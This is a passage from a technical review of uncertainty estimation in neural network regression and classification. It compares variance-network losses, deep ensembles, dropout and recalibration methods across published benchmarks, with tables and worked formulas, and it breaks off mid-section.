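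More data did not always improve coverage. The ensemble's coverage on Concrete fell from 47% at 30 examples to 39% at 500, although its CRPS improved from 0.48 to 0.42. The errors in the predicted means shrank, but the intervals narrowed faster.

The low coverage on Concrete and Yacht probably partly reflects distribution shift. Zhan and colleagues also tested conformal prediction, which sets the width of its intervals from errors on held-out examples. Its average coverage should be close to 90% whenever the test data resemble the training data. It reached 90% on Kin8nm and 92% on Energy, but only 59% on Concrete with 500 examples and 71% on Yacht with 100. The test sets for those two datasets probably differ from the data available for training, perhaps because the split followed the order of the original file.

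### The winner depends on the dataset

In the companion paper, Zhan and colleagues treat each score as the sum of a method's true average, an effect shared by all methods trained on the same examples, and noise whose size depends on the method. A Bayesian analysis of the 50 runs gives the probability that one method's true average is better than another's. The table shows the probability that dropout's true average CRPS is lower than the ensemble's.

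| Training examples | Synthetic | Energy | Concrete | Kin8nm | Yacht |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 1.00 | – |
| 500 | 1.00 | – | 0.95 | 1.00 | – |

Dropout performed best at every size on Kin8nm, the dataset that features most in the first paper, and the ensemble was clearly best on Yacht at 50 and 100 examples. On Energy, the ranking reversed between 100 and 200 examples. With 500 examples of Concrete, Bayes by backprop beat both (0.366, against 0.405 for dropout and 0.416 for the ensemble). A rule that implicit methods do better on small datasets would therefore fail on one of these five datasets, and on another once the dataset grew.

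A method that is better on average can still score worse in a single experiment. On the synthetic data with 50 examples, dropout's average CRPS was almost certainly lower (0.192 against 0.206), but the runs varied enough that comparing one new run of each method would rank them correctly only about 72% of the time.

### Variance networks with plenty of data

These experiments train almost 5,000 weights on at most 2,000 examples. Ethier (2025), in *Heteroscedastic Neural Networks for Path Loss Prediction with Link-Specific Uncertainty*, trained variance networks of about the same size on hundreds of thousands of measurements. The networks predict path loss, the weakening of a radio signal between transmitter and receiver, from the frequency, the distance and the total depth of obstacles along the path.

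The data came from measurement drives in six British towns and cities. Ethier held out each place in turn and trained ten times on the other five, for 60 runs per design. One design computed the mean and variance in a single network, another split into two branches after the first layer, and the third used two separate networks. Each design had about 4,500 weights. The intervals had a target coverage of 95%.

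| Design | Typical error (dB) | Coverage | Interval width (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared network | 7.4 ± 0.1 | 95.1% ± 0.4 | 29.6 ± 0.4 |
| Two branches | 7.7 ± 0.2 | 94.7% ± 0.6 | 30.0 ± 0.6 |
| Two separate networks | 8.3 ± 1.5 | 95.0% ± 1.2 | 32.5 ± 6.1 |

With this much data, a single variance network was stable and well calibrated, even in places absent from its training data. A variance head trained on the ordinary NLL can therefore be stable. Ethier's networks also used dropout and early stopping during training, and either could have helped.

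Average coverage can hide instability. The separate networks' coverage was almost exactly on target, but the width of their intervals varied 15 times as much as the shared network's. In the ten runs that held out London, the width was 33.0 ± 9.1 dB. Ethier suggests that sharing features regularises the network. Nix and Weigend instead advised giving the variance its own hidden layer, but a second set of features can extract little more from three simple inputs.

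### Bayes by backprop with 56 training examples

At the other extreme, Monemi and colleagues retrained Bayes by backprop on data about riboflavin production in bacteria, with 4,088 gene measurements for each of 71 samples. They made ten random splits of the data, each with 56 training and 15 test samples. One version of the method fixed the noise variance in advance, and the other learned a distribution over it.

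When the inputs were reduced to ten summary variables, the 95% intervals covered 80% of outcomes with the fixed variance and 98% with the learned one. With all 4,088 inputs and a different prior, they covered 72% and 100%. The learned variance corrected the overconfidence, but probably too much in the second case, where the intervals were almost three times as wide (3.84 against 1.34).

Changing only how the noise variance was treated moved coverage by 18 to 28 percentage points. The small test sets limit how well the repeated splits can measure stability. With 15 test samples and a true coverage of 80%, chance alone gives the measured coverage a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the observed standard deviation was 9.

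### How predicted uncertainty shrinks with data

The variance of a score across runs differs from the uncertainty a trained method reports. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) studied how the reported uncertainty changes as the training set grows. In Bayesian linear regression with N training examples, the epistemic part eventually falls in proportion to 1/N, so doubling the data halves it. That result need not carry over to neural networks, where many different settings of the weights give the same predictions.

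The experiments use classification tasks, so they measure uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction, aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of the individual predictions, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the two. Suppose there are two classes, and one dropout pass gives the first class a probability of 0.9 while another gives it 0.1. The average is 0.5, with an entropy of 0.693. Each pass alone has an entropy of 0.325, so the epistemic uncertainty is 0.368.

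Rosso and colleagues trained image classifiers on increasingly large fractions of standard datasets and estimated uncertainty with dropout, deep ensembles of five or ten networks, and sampling from the posterior of the first layers. Epistemic uncertainty usually fell roughly as a power of the training set size, but the exponent varied unpredictably with the architecture, dropout rate and optimiser. Many of the fits use only four training sizes, from 25% to 100% of the data, a range so short that many curves look like power laws. The evidence was stronger for a small two-class problem, where training sets ranged from 100 to a million points and a line fitted to the smaller sets predicted the epistemic uncertainty at the larger ones well.

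Epistemic uncertainty did not always fall with more data. It rose in dropout networks trained with a method that seeks weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. It stayed flat when the language model Phi-2 was fine-tuned, probably because the fine-tuning data were tiny compared with the pretraining data. Label noise does not depend on the size of the training set, yet the aleatoric estimate often fell as the set grew, which is another sign that it is entangled with the epistemic estimate.

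The decline for dropout seems to conflict with Osband's objection that a fixed dropout rate gives a spread that need not shrink. A formula in Rosso and colleagues' appendix suggests how both can be right. If f is a classifier's raw output and π the probability it implies, then

$$\mathrm{Var}[\pi] \approx \big(\pi(1-\pi)\big)^2\,\mathrm{Var}[f]$$

When the typical probability rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the same spread in the raw output produces a variance in the probability about 83 times smaller. Dropout's epistemic estimate can therefore fall because the classifier has become more confident, even if the raw outputs vary as much between random passes as before. Regression has no such effect, which fits the earlier finding that dropout's uncertainty in regression stayed about the same as data accumulated.

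*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* argues that Rosso and colleagues' results describe only the part of epistemic uncertainty that appears as disagreement. In its own experiments with small character-level language models, data had a weaker effect. Disagreement between separately trained models changed little once the training text exceeded about 25 bytes per parameter, whereas in linear regression it declines steadily as 1/N.

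In the same experiments, models that shared the first part of their training and then continued on differently ordered data disagreed less than models trained separately throughout. The disagreement shrank predictably the later they branched. Restarting from a shared checkpoint saves computation, but it would understate how much the predictions change when someone retrains the whole model.

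## Experiments that change how the variance is trained

The peaks in Zhan and colleagues' results could mean that direct variance prediction is inherently unstable, or only that the ordinary NLL is a poor way to train it. Their success with beta-NLL suggests that the loss is the problem, but they compared few alternatives. Other researchers have changed the loss, the penalties on the weights or the data used to fit the variance. They disagree about whether the NLL harms the predicted mean, but largely agree that it can make the predicted variance far too small.

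### Gains and losses from beta-NLL

The debate began when Seitzer and colleagues found that they could fit a noisy sine wave with squared error but not with the NLL. They repeated the test across several network sizes and learning rates. Larger networks and higher learning rates helped, but the NLL still failed at most settings, while beta-NLL with β = 0.5 fitted the wave without difficulty. On a second sine wave, whose noise grows along the curve, both losses fitted the mean and learned almost the same variances inside the training range.

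The table shows results on larger problems and includes squared error to measure accuracy. In the two motion tasks, the network predicts how an object will move, either along a line or in a simulated robot's workspace, when an agent acts on it. In the depth task, the network uses photographs to estimate distances. Higher log-likelihoods are better, and ± marks a standard deviation.

| Task | Error, NLL | Error, beta-NLL (0.5) | Error, squared error | Log-likelihood, NLL | Log-likelihood, beta-NLL (0.5) |
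|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building energy use | 2.25 ± 0.34 | 1.12 ± 0.25 | 0.92 ± 0.11 | −3.22 ± 1.41 | −2.41 ± 0.72 |
| Yacht resistance | 1.22 ± 0.47 | 2.35 ± 1.44 | 0.78 ± 0.25 | −2.86 ± 5.18 | −2.47 ± 1.68 |
| Sliding object | 0.0192 ± 0.006 | 0.0064 ± 0.002 | 0.0068 ± 0.001 | 7.97 ± 3.62 | 9.28 ± 0.75 |
| Robot moving an object | 0.00163 ± 0.00008 | 0.00096 ± 0.00002 | 0.00103 ± 0.00000 | 18.72 ± 7.32 | 24.68 ± 0.08 |
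| Depth from photographs | 0.385 | 0.379 | 0.378 | −4.52 | −7.50 |

The largest gain in accuracy came on the sliding object, where the error fell by two-thirds. The network trained with the NLL had predicted high variances for a group of hard cases, which had little influence on its training. Inspection showed that these were the most important cases because they captured physical interactions. Gains on the 12 standard regression datasets were smaller. Beta-NLL was statistically tied with the most accurate method on seven of them, the NLL on five and squared error on all 12.

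Beta-NLL also made results more consistent across runs, reducing the standard deviation of the log-likelihood over five random starts from 7.32 to 0.08 on the robot task. A Student-t likelihood was just as consistent on that task and scored higher, at 30.44 ± 0.08. On the sliding object, it scored 11.30 ± 0.03, but its predicted mean had an error of 0.0155, not much better than with the NLL. A consistent log-likelihood therefore doesn't guarantee a well-fitted mean. Under a normal distribution, the penalty for a large error grows with the square of the error, but under a Student-t distribution it grows only with the logarithm, so a few overconfident predictions change the average log-likelihood much less.

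On the depth task, beta-NLL reduced the error by less than 2% and made the log-likelihood much worse. The log-likelihood also got worse when networks generated small pictures of clothing, falling from 1,940 to 1,639, while the error fell from 0.170 to 0.125. Changing the weights in the loss can improve the mean without making the variances fit new data.

### Training until the mean converges

Jordahn and colleagues generally did not find the problem with the mean when they compared six ways of training on 13 targets: ten properties of small molecules, people's ages in photographs, house prices in California and the release years of songs. The training sets ranged from about 13,000 houses to 371,000 songs.

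For every method, they chose when to stop training by the error of the predicted mean on held-out data, not by the NLL. They then used the same data to find one factor per model to scale all of that model's predicted variances. Each result is an average over three runs, or five for houses and songs. The first table gives the mean absolute error for six of the targets, each in its own unit. The orbital energy is for the highest occupied orbital, and the internal energy is at absolute zero.

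| Target | Squared error | NLL | Natural parameters | Beta-NLL | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarisability of molecules | 0.077 | 0.044 | 0.045 | 0.043 | 0.050 |
| Orbital energy | 26.6 | 25.4 | 25.8 | 25.3 | 26.7 |
| Internal energy | 5.64 | 5.89 | 5.96 | 5.48 | 5.62 |
| Age | 4.88 | 4.86 | 4.90 | 4.87 | 4.88 |
| House prices | 0.308 | 0.291 | 0.289 | 0.304 | 0.303 |
| Release year | 5.99 | 5.92 | 5.93 | 5.94 | 5.99 |

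The second table gives the NLL after rescaling (lower is better). The post-hoc method fits a variance to the network trained on squared error, so it has the same mean as that network.

| Target | Constant variance | NLL | Natural parameters | Beta-NLL | Faithful | Post hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarisability of molecules | −0.41 | −1.36 | −1.29 | −1.40 | −0.67 | −1.04 |
| Orbital energy | −1.69 | −1.94 | −1.91 | −1.92 | −1.72 | −1.96 |
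| Internal energy | −2.85 | −2.93 | −2.98 | −2.86 | −2.32 | −3.46 |
| Age | 3.43 | 3.37 | 3.41 | 3.32 | 3.60 | 3.25 |
| House prices | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Release year | 3.60 | 3.38 | 3.38 | 3.35 | 3.38 | 3.36 |

The ordinary NLL gave the most accurate mean for release years and beat squared error on five of these six targets. Its largest apparent advantage, on polarisability, probably comes from a failed run of the squared-error network, so training can apparently be erratic even without a variance head. That network's average of 0.077 has a standard error of 0.026, as two runs near 0.05 and one near 0.13 would give. The faithful loss of Stirn and colleagues, which should train the mean exactly as squared error does, scored 0.050.

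A trace of the problem that Seitzer and colleagues described remains. On internal energy and three closely related energies, training with the NLL gave errors 4% to 7% higher than training with squared error, a gap of about three or four standard errors in each case. Beta-NLL removed most or all of this gap. The effect is small compared with the threefold difference on the sliding object.

### How far the variances had shrunk

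Before rescaling, the network trained on the ordinary NLL scored 281 for orbital energy on new molecules, compared with −1.94 afterwards. If squared errors are on average k times the predicted variance, the best rescaling lowers the NLL by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(k-1-\log k)$$

A drop of 283 means k was about 570, so a typical error was about 24 predicted standard deviations. With beta-NLL, the NLL before rescaling was 62, which corresponds to about 12 standard deviations. Beta-NLL halved the overconfidence on this target but did not reduce it on internal energy (30.1, against 28.5 for the ordinary NLL).

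The house-price and release-year datasets showed little of this. Jordahn and colleagues suggest that training on them stopped before the networks could fit every example exactly.

Rescaling works if the variances are in the right order and only their overall size is wrong. This was often the case, but for the four related energies, only the post-hoc method gave variances that differed usefully between test molecules. For internal energy, the ordinary NLL was better at recognising molecules from another dataset. It gave an unfamiliar molecule a higher variance than a familiar one 91% of the time, compared with 71% for the post-hoc method. For orbital energy, the post-hoc method was better, at 87% compared with 68%.

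A single multiplier also cannot correct the shape of the distribution. After rescaling, the NLL's 90% intervals covered 93.7% of outcomes, averaged over all 13 targets, and its 99% intervals covered 98.0%. The 90% intervals cover too much and the 99% intervals too little because the errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution.

### Fitting the variance after the mean

The post-hoc method, which averages one linear variance head per layer, had the best NLL on most targets, though beta-NLL did better on house prices and release years. On one of the molecular energies, the post-hoc method outperformed the jointly trained networks using only 200 held-out examples, about 0.2% of the training set's size.

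Variance heads on the last layer usually did worse than heads on middle layers. To find out why, Jordahn and colleagues replaced the last layer's linear head with a small neural network. With well-chosen weight decay, the network closed the gap on ten of the 13 targets, but it failed completely when the weight decay was badly chosen. On those ten targets, the last layer still contained the information about the variance, but not in a form a linear head could use.

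The method also works on models too large to retrain. Jordahn and colleagues applied it to two models that predict molecular energies, each already trained on 100 million molecules. With 10,000 held-out molecules, it lowered the NLL relative to a constant variance from 0.29 to −1.36 for one model and from −0.35 to −1.94 for the other.

Deep ensembles can have the opposite problem and overestimate the variance, because each member learns the variance of its own errors, which partly cancel when the predictions are averaged. Suppose each member's error has a shared part with variance 1 and an independent part with variance 4. Each variance head may then learn a variance of 5, but the average of five members has an error variance of only 1 + 4/5 = 1.8. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* reports such overestimates for noise-free particle-physics data and corrects them by training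 one additional network to predict the variance of the ensemble's average.

### Tests of natural parameters

Natural parameters remove the division by the variance from one gradient, so they should help if that division makes training unstable. They may also work well with weight decay. *On the Identifiability and Estimation of Causal Location-Scale Noise Models* notes that, for a single layer, weights centred on zero make a predicted variance of 1 the most likely. This suits outcomes scaled to a variance of 1.

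In Jordahn and colleagues' experiments, however, natural parameters gave about the same accuracy as the ordinary NLL and did not prevent the variances from shrinking. Before rescaling, the NLL for orbital energy was 264 with natural parameters and 281 without them.

The particle-physics study used 1.1 million simulated collisions and trained networks to reproduce a quantity that is slow to calculate. Without noise, the ordinary NLL gave the most accurate predictions, followed by squared error and then natural parameters, although natural parameters produced a much narrower range of predicted variances. The physicists' explanation for the lower accuracy of natural parameters is that all the remaining error comes from the model when there is no noise, and natural parameters spread it across both outputs, which makes training harder. With 5% noise everywhere, the two versions of the NLL performed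 similarly, and both did better than squared error. The physicists suggest that natural parameters may help only when the noise varies between inputs, but they did not compare the losses in that case.

In *CAAL*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested seven losses on simulated air pollution, where the noise does vary. They trained ensembles to predict how evenly chemicals are spread among airborne particles, and used the ensembles to choose which simulations to add to the training data. Natural parameters gave the least accurate predictions under eight of the ten selection strategies. When simulations were added at random, natural parameters explained a 0.656 share of the variation, compared with 0.730 for the ordinary NLL, 0.728 for beta-NLL with β = 0.5 and 0.715 for the faithful loss.

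These are the best scores from each series of training rounds, so small differences mean little. The same architecture trained on all the data scored 0.697, lower than its scores with many of the smaller training sets. Every loss used the same training settings, which may partly explain the low score for natural parameters. Training lasted at most 100 passes through the data, and Fishkov and colleagues had found that natural parameters need more steps.

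Jiang and colleagues' own loss resembles the faithful one but lets the variance weakly influence the shared features. With random additions, it scored 0.731, almost the same as the ordinary NLL. With their own selection strategy, it scored 0.762 against 0.730 for the NLL, which also fluctuated more in the early rounds. The choice of loss therefore seems to matter more when the predicted uncertainty is also used to select the next training data.

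### A narrow range of good penalties

Wong-Toi and colleagues kept the ordinary NLL and varied only the penalties on the mean and variance networks. They trained models over a grid of penalty settings, using simulated data, standard regression datasets and a large climate simulation. The results fell into five groups, arranged on the grid in much the same way for different datasets.

| Penalties | Predicted mean | Predicted variance |
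|---|---|---|
| Very strong on both | Flat | Constant |
| Strong on the mean, weaker on the variance | Flat | Follows the errors |
| Weak overall, mostly on the mean | Does not overfit | Equals each squared error |
| Too weak on the mean | Passes through the data | Close to zero |
| Narrow range in between | Follows the signal | Follows the noise |

Two equations from their theory explain the extreme cases. Let ρ be the weight on fitting the data, 1 − ρ the weight on the penalties, and γ the share of the penalties that falls on the mean. If r is the error of the mean at an input x and p(x) is the density of the data there, the best functions satisfy

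$$\frac{r}{\sigma^2}=\frac{2(1-\rho)\gamma}{\rho}\,\frac{\Delta\mu}{p(x)}, \qquad r^2=\sigma^2+\frac{4(1-\rho)(1-\gamma)}{\rho}\,\frac{\Delta(1/\sigma^2)}{p(x)}$$

where Δ measures curvature. With no penalty on the mean (γ = 0), the first equation makes every error zero, so the mean passes through every data point. With no penalty on the variance (γ = 1), the second makes each variance equal to the squared error at that point. Both penalties are divided by p(x), so the same setting smooths the functions more where data are sparse.

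Wong-Toi and colleagues report sharp boundaries and differences between repeated runs, which might explain the peaks at intermediate sample sizes. With a fixed penalty, adding data makes an exact fit harder. At some sample size, a network might lie close to a boundary, where its random start determines which kind of fit it reaches. If this conjecture is right, the best penalty depends on the amount of data.

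### Growing or shrinking variances

If growing variances slow the learning of the mean, a network should fit some of its training points badly and predict large variances there. The same network should do better when trained with squared error, and rescaling the variances should not correct the mean. If overfitting shrinks the variances, the network should instead fit its training points almost exactly, and new outcomes should lie many predicted standard deviations from the predicted mean. Using held-out data to adjust the variances should then correct much of the error.

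The sine wave and the sliding object clearly match the first description, and Jordahn and colleagues' molecules match the second. Detlefsen and colleagues also found variances that were too small. They used more than 130 years of daily maximum temperatures, so they could calculate the true variance for each day of the year. An ordinary variance network and Monte Carlo dropout both severely underestimated it, while a deep ensemble came close.

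They also tested four changes to training on four standard datasets. Building each training batch from neighbouring points and using a Student-t likelihood improved the log-likelihood most. Updating the mean and variance in turn, instead of together, helped less. The two more effective changes both address the shortage of nearby points for estimating a variance, which suggests that this shortage was the greater problem. But log-likelihood penalises small variances so heavily that such changes would improve it even if the mean also needed correcting.

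Both faults can occur in one network, but growing variances are the more likely cause of the peaks that Zhan and colleagues found. Beta-NLL removed the peaks, although it did not prevent shrinkage in Jordahn and colleagues' experiments. CRPS penalises shrinkage only mildly.

A direct test would retrain four versions of the network 50 times each on the robot-arm data with 500 examples, where the peak was highest. An additional set of held-out examples would be available for fitting the variance. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the spread of CRPS between runs.

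| Version | If growing variances are the cause | If shrinking variances are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| NLL for mean and variance | Large spread | Large spread |
| Faithful loss | Small spread | Large spread |
| Mean from the NLL, variance refitted on held-out data | Large spread | Small spread |
| Mean from squared error, variance fitted on held-out data | Small spread | Small spread |

A large spread in all four versions would suggest ordinary overfitting of the mean, unrelated to the variance head. Recording the mean's error on training and test points would help confirm the cause. Jordahn and colleagues compared most of the necessary losses, but with only three to five runs and one training size per dataset.

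## Benchmark comparisons, before and after recalibration

Rescaling predicted variances on held-out data can change which method looks best. In Jordahn and colleagues' experiments, for example, it erased beta-NLL's large lead over ordinary NLL on one molecular target. The benchmarks that made deep ensembles the standard method, mostly published between 2019 and 2024, either skipped this step or recalibrated only some of the methods. Most of them tested classifiers, which have no variance head.

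### Growing image corruption

Two benchmarks from 2019 did much to establish ensembles. One, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), trained classifiers on ordinary data and tested them on increasingly distorted inputs. It distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, each at five strengths. A classifier that stays calibrated should lose confidence as quickly as it loses accuracy.

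The comparison covered a single network, the same network after temperature scaling (a simple recalibration, explained below), Monte Carlo dropout, Bayes by backprop and an ensemble of ten networks. Dropout and Bayes by backprop averaged their predictions over 128 passes. The table gives the expected calibration error over all 80 distorted versions of each test set. A quarter of the versions had an error above the upper quartile.

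| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Single network, temperature scaled | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Bayes by backprop | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

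On CIFAR-10, dropout and the ensemble had almost the same median error, and the ensemble did better only under the harsher distortions. On ImageNet, dropout was much better calibrated than the single network, but its probabilities were less informative about individual images, so its median Brier score was slightly worse (0.754 against 0.733; lower is better). The ensemble did best on both calibration and Brier score (0.667).

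To check whether the ensemble won only because it had more weights, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the single and dropout networks. This improved neither accuracy nor calibration under medium or strong distortion. However, doubling the filters gives a network only roughly four times the weights, while the ensemble had ten times as many. Ensembles of up to 50 networks did better still, but five networks gave most of the gain.

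The rankings differed on other data. On handwritten digits, Bayes by backprop was the least accurate method on ordinary test images but had by far the best Brier score on strongly rotated or displaced ones. On a dataset of 37 million online advertisements, Bayes by backprop failed to train properly, and dropout had a lower median calibration error than the ensemble (0.085 against 0.100).

### Equal numbers of members and passes

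An ensemble of ten networks and a dropout network with 128 passes use different amounts of computation as well as different methods. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2019), in *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*, therefore compared ensembles and dropout at the same number of members or passes, M. They used two driving tasks. In depth completion, a network combines a photograph with scattered laser measurements to predict the distance at every pixel. In segmentation, it labels each pixel as road, car, pavement and so on. They trained on computer-generated street scenes and tested on real ones, so all the results involve distribution shift.

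The depth networks had a variance head, which is unusual in a large benchmark. Gustafsson and colleagues evaluated the ranking of the predicted uncertainties separately from their size. For the ranking, they removed the most uncertain pixels step by step and compared the remaining error with the error left after removing the worst predictions first. A network can score perfectly on this test even if its standard deviations are all ten times too small. For the size, they formed intervals at 100 confidence levels and measured the gap between stated and actual coverage. If a 90% interval contains 70% of the true depths, the gap at that level is 0.20.

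On the depth task, ensembles ranked pixels by uncertainty better than dropout did at every M up to 32. As M grew, the ensembles' calibration improved, while dropout's steadily worsened. Dropout with a variance head can count the effect of the random masks twice. If the intervals were already wide enough, this would worsen calibration as M grew, but Gustafsson and colleagues did not test this explanation.

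On segmentation, both ensembling and dropout improved as M increased to 16. The ensemble's calibration error fell sharply and then levelled off, as the ensemble went from clearly overconfident to slightly underconfident. Dropout was still somewhat overconfident with 16 passes. Gustafsson and colleagues concluded that ensembling should be the new default. Using the same M for both methods equalizes the compute needed for prediction, but not for training.

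### Pretrained networks

Both benchmarks mainly used networks trained for the task at hand. In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) mostly fine-tuned pretrained networks instead. Their data came from WILDS, a collection of datasets in which the shift arises in real use: animal photographs from new camera locations, satellite images from later years, or product reviews by new reviewers.

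The comparison uses the expected calibration error without the absolute value, so its sign shows the direction of miscalibration, with negative values meaning overconfidence. It also includes ensembles built from networks trained with dropout, Bayes by backprop and other Bayesian methods, as well as from ordinary networks.

On the three image classification tasks, every kind of ensemble was more accurate and better calibrated than any method based on a single network. Seligmann and colleagues attribute much of the improvement in calibration to ensembles being less confident. Lower confidence helps if the members are overconfident, but when they were already well calibrated, the ensemble tended to be underconfident.

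Ensembles did not help on two text tasks, detecting toxic comments and predicting the star ratings of reviews. The most accurate methods were Bayes by backprop, applied only to the last layer, and a related variational method. On the reviews, both were significantly more overconfident than ordinary fine-tuning. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the ensembles failed because all members started from the same pretrained weights and ended up at the same solution. This cannot be the full explanation, because their image ensembles worked even though the members also shared a pretrained starting point and differed only in the last layer. Both text tasks used one small language model, DistilBERT, so the failure may be specific to it.

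The study's only large regression task was estimating the wealth of African communities from satellite images. Ensembles were consistently better calibrated on this task than methods that capture a single solution, but about equally accurate. Bayes by backprop was one of the best-calibrated methods when used alone, but an ensemble of networks trained with it was the worst calibrated of the Bayesian ensembles.

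### Different winners for different tasks

A method that scores well on one use of uncertainty may not score well on another. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested 19 methods on 13 tasks, using ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They trained each method five times with its best settings. On ImageNet, no method performed best on every task.

| Use of the uncertainty | Result on ImageNet |
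|---|---|
| Recognising distorted images | The Mahalanobis method, which measures distance from the training data, did best |
| Predicting how much human labellers disagree | Almost all methods had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 |
| Telling right answers from wrong ones | Most methods were within 0.014 of an ordinary network |
| Declining to answer uncertain cases | Most methods were within 0.03 of one another |
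| Giving calibrated probabilities | Temperature scaling and a Laplace approximation improved greatly on an ordinary network |

The Mahalanobis method did well because it was tuned on the same strength of distortion as the test, and its advantage vanished at the next strength up. Temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around a trained network's weights, were also tuned on held-out data, in their case to improve calibration, and they too did well at what they were tuned for.

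Mucsányi and colleagues also found that results on small images did not reliably predict results on large ones. On nine of the 13 tasks, the rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a rank correlation of 0.5 or less. On ImageNet, the uncertainty estimates separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well on distorted images as on clean ones, even when accuracy fell below 25%. On CIFAR-10, they did this less well as accuracy fell. Much of the research on uncertainty, including several of the experiments that favour ensembles, uses CIFAR-10.

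### How recalibration works

Recalibration leaves the trained network alone and adjusts its stated uncertainty, using examples that played no part in training. Temperature scaling does this for classifiers. A classifier computes a score z for each class c and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same number T:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(z_c/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

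A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. The class with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Practitioners usually choose T by minimising the NLL on the held-out examples. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier is 90% confident in every held-out case but right in only 80% of them. The odds should be 4 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, so the best temperature is log 9 / log 4 = 1.58. The same temperature would reduce a confidence of 99% to 95%.

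Variance scaling is the equivalent for regression. It multiplies every predicted variance by one factor s. If the NLL is averaged over n held-out examples, it is lowest when

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(y_i-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

The variance scaling factor s is the average squared error, measured in units of the predicted variance. Suppose nine held-out wind forecasts miss by 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 predicted standard deviations. The squares add up to 36, so s = 36/9 = 4 and every standard deviation doubles. For a forecast of 10 metres per second with an original standard deviation of 1, scaling widens the 90% interval from 8.4–11.6 to 6.7–13.3.

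Variance scaling still assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution. Conformal prediction drops this assumption and takes the width of the interval directly from the ranked errors:

1. Compute a score for each of n held-out examples, such as the absolute error divided by the predicted standard deviation.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. For coverage of 1 − α, take the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and call it q.
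4. For a new input, report the interval from μ − qσ to μ + qσ.

With the nine wind forecasts and a target of 90%, the position is 10 × 0.9 = 9, so q is the largest score, 4. The forecast of 10 with a standard deviation of 1 gets an interval from 6 to 14. For a target of 95%, the position is 9.5, which rounds up to 10, but there are only nine scores, so the interval would be infinitely wide. A finite 95% interval requires at least 19 held-out examples.

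The coverage guarantee assumes that the new example is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that their order carries no information. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls at or below position k is at least k/(n + 1). This holds for any network, however bad its variance estimates are, as long as the network did not train on the held-out examples.

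Gillis and Trappenberg stress two limits of the guarantee. It assumes exchangeability, which fails under distribution shift. It also applies only to average coverage over all inputs, so intervals that contain 99% of outcomes on calm days and 81% on equally common stormy days satisfy a 90% guarantee. A third limit is that the guarantee averages over the choice of held-out examples, so coverage can be well below 90% for a particular small held-out set. For scores without ties, the true coverage of a 90% interval has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points when built from nine examples and about 1 point when built from 1,000.

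### Classification rankings after temperature scaling

It makes little sense to reject a method for miscalibration that a few held-out examples can correct. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, argue that researchers should compare log-likelihoods only at each method's best temperature. They fit the temperature on a random half of the test set, score the method on the other half, and average the results over five such splits.

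Scaling changed some of the rankings. On ImageNet, giving each ensemble member a different random crop of the image worsened the log-likelihood before scaling but improved it afterwards. On several CIFAR architectures, scaling removed most of the lead that dropout, variational inference and other Bayesian methods had over ordinary networks, and in most cases the ordinary networks matched them.

Deep ensembles kept their lead after scaling. Ashukha and colleagues scored each method by how many separately trained networks an ensemble would need to match its scaled log-likelihood. Many methods that averaged dozens of predictions only matched an ensemble of a few networks. Dropout, variational inference and a Laplace approximation, which all work around one trained solution, did worst. The best alternatives collected networks from different solutions during one long training run. However, the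 scaled log-likelihood had a correlation above 0.95 with accuracy, so a lead on this score may mostly reflect more accurate predictions.

It also matters whether the scaling happens before or after averaging. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (Rahaman and Thiery, 2020), the members of one ensemble were well calibrated after temperature scaling, but their average was badly underconfident. To see why, suppose two networks each predict a yes-or-no event that happens half the time. Each is right 80% of the time, always states 80% confidence, and errs independently of the other. If both favour "yes", their average is still 80%, but the chance that they are right is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 94%. If they disagree, the average is 50%, which is correct. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to the average turns 80% into 94% and leaves 50% unchanged.

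Rahaman and Thiery prove that this happens generally in two-class problems. They define a deviation from calibration as

$$\mathrm{DC}(p) = E\big[(Y-p)^2 - p(1-p)\big]$$

where Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. It is zero for a calibrated classifier, and negative values indicate underconfidence. Averaging several classifiers gives the average of their deviations minus twice the variance between their probabilities. In the example, both networks have a deviation of zero and their average has one of −0.058. Any disagreement between calibrated members therefore makes their average underconfident.

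Their results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, show the size of the effect.

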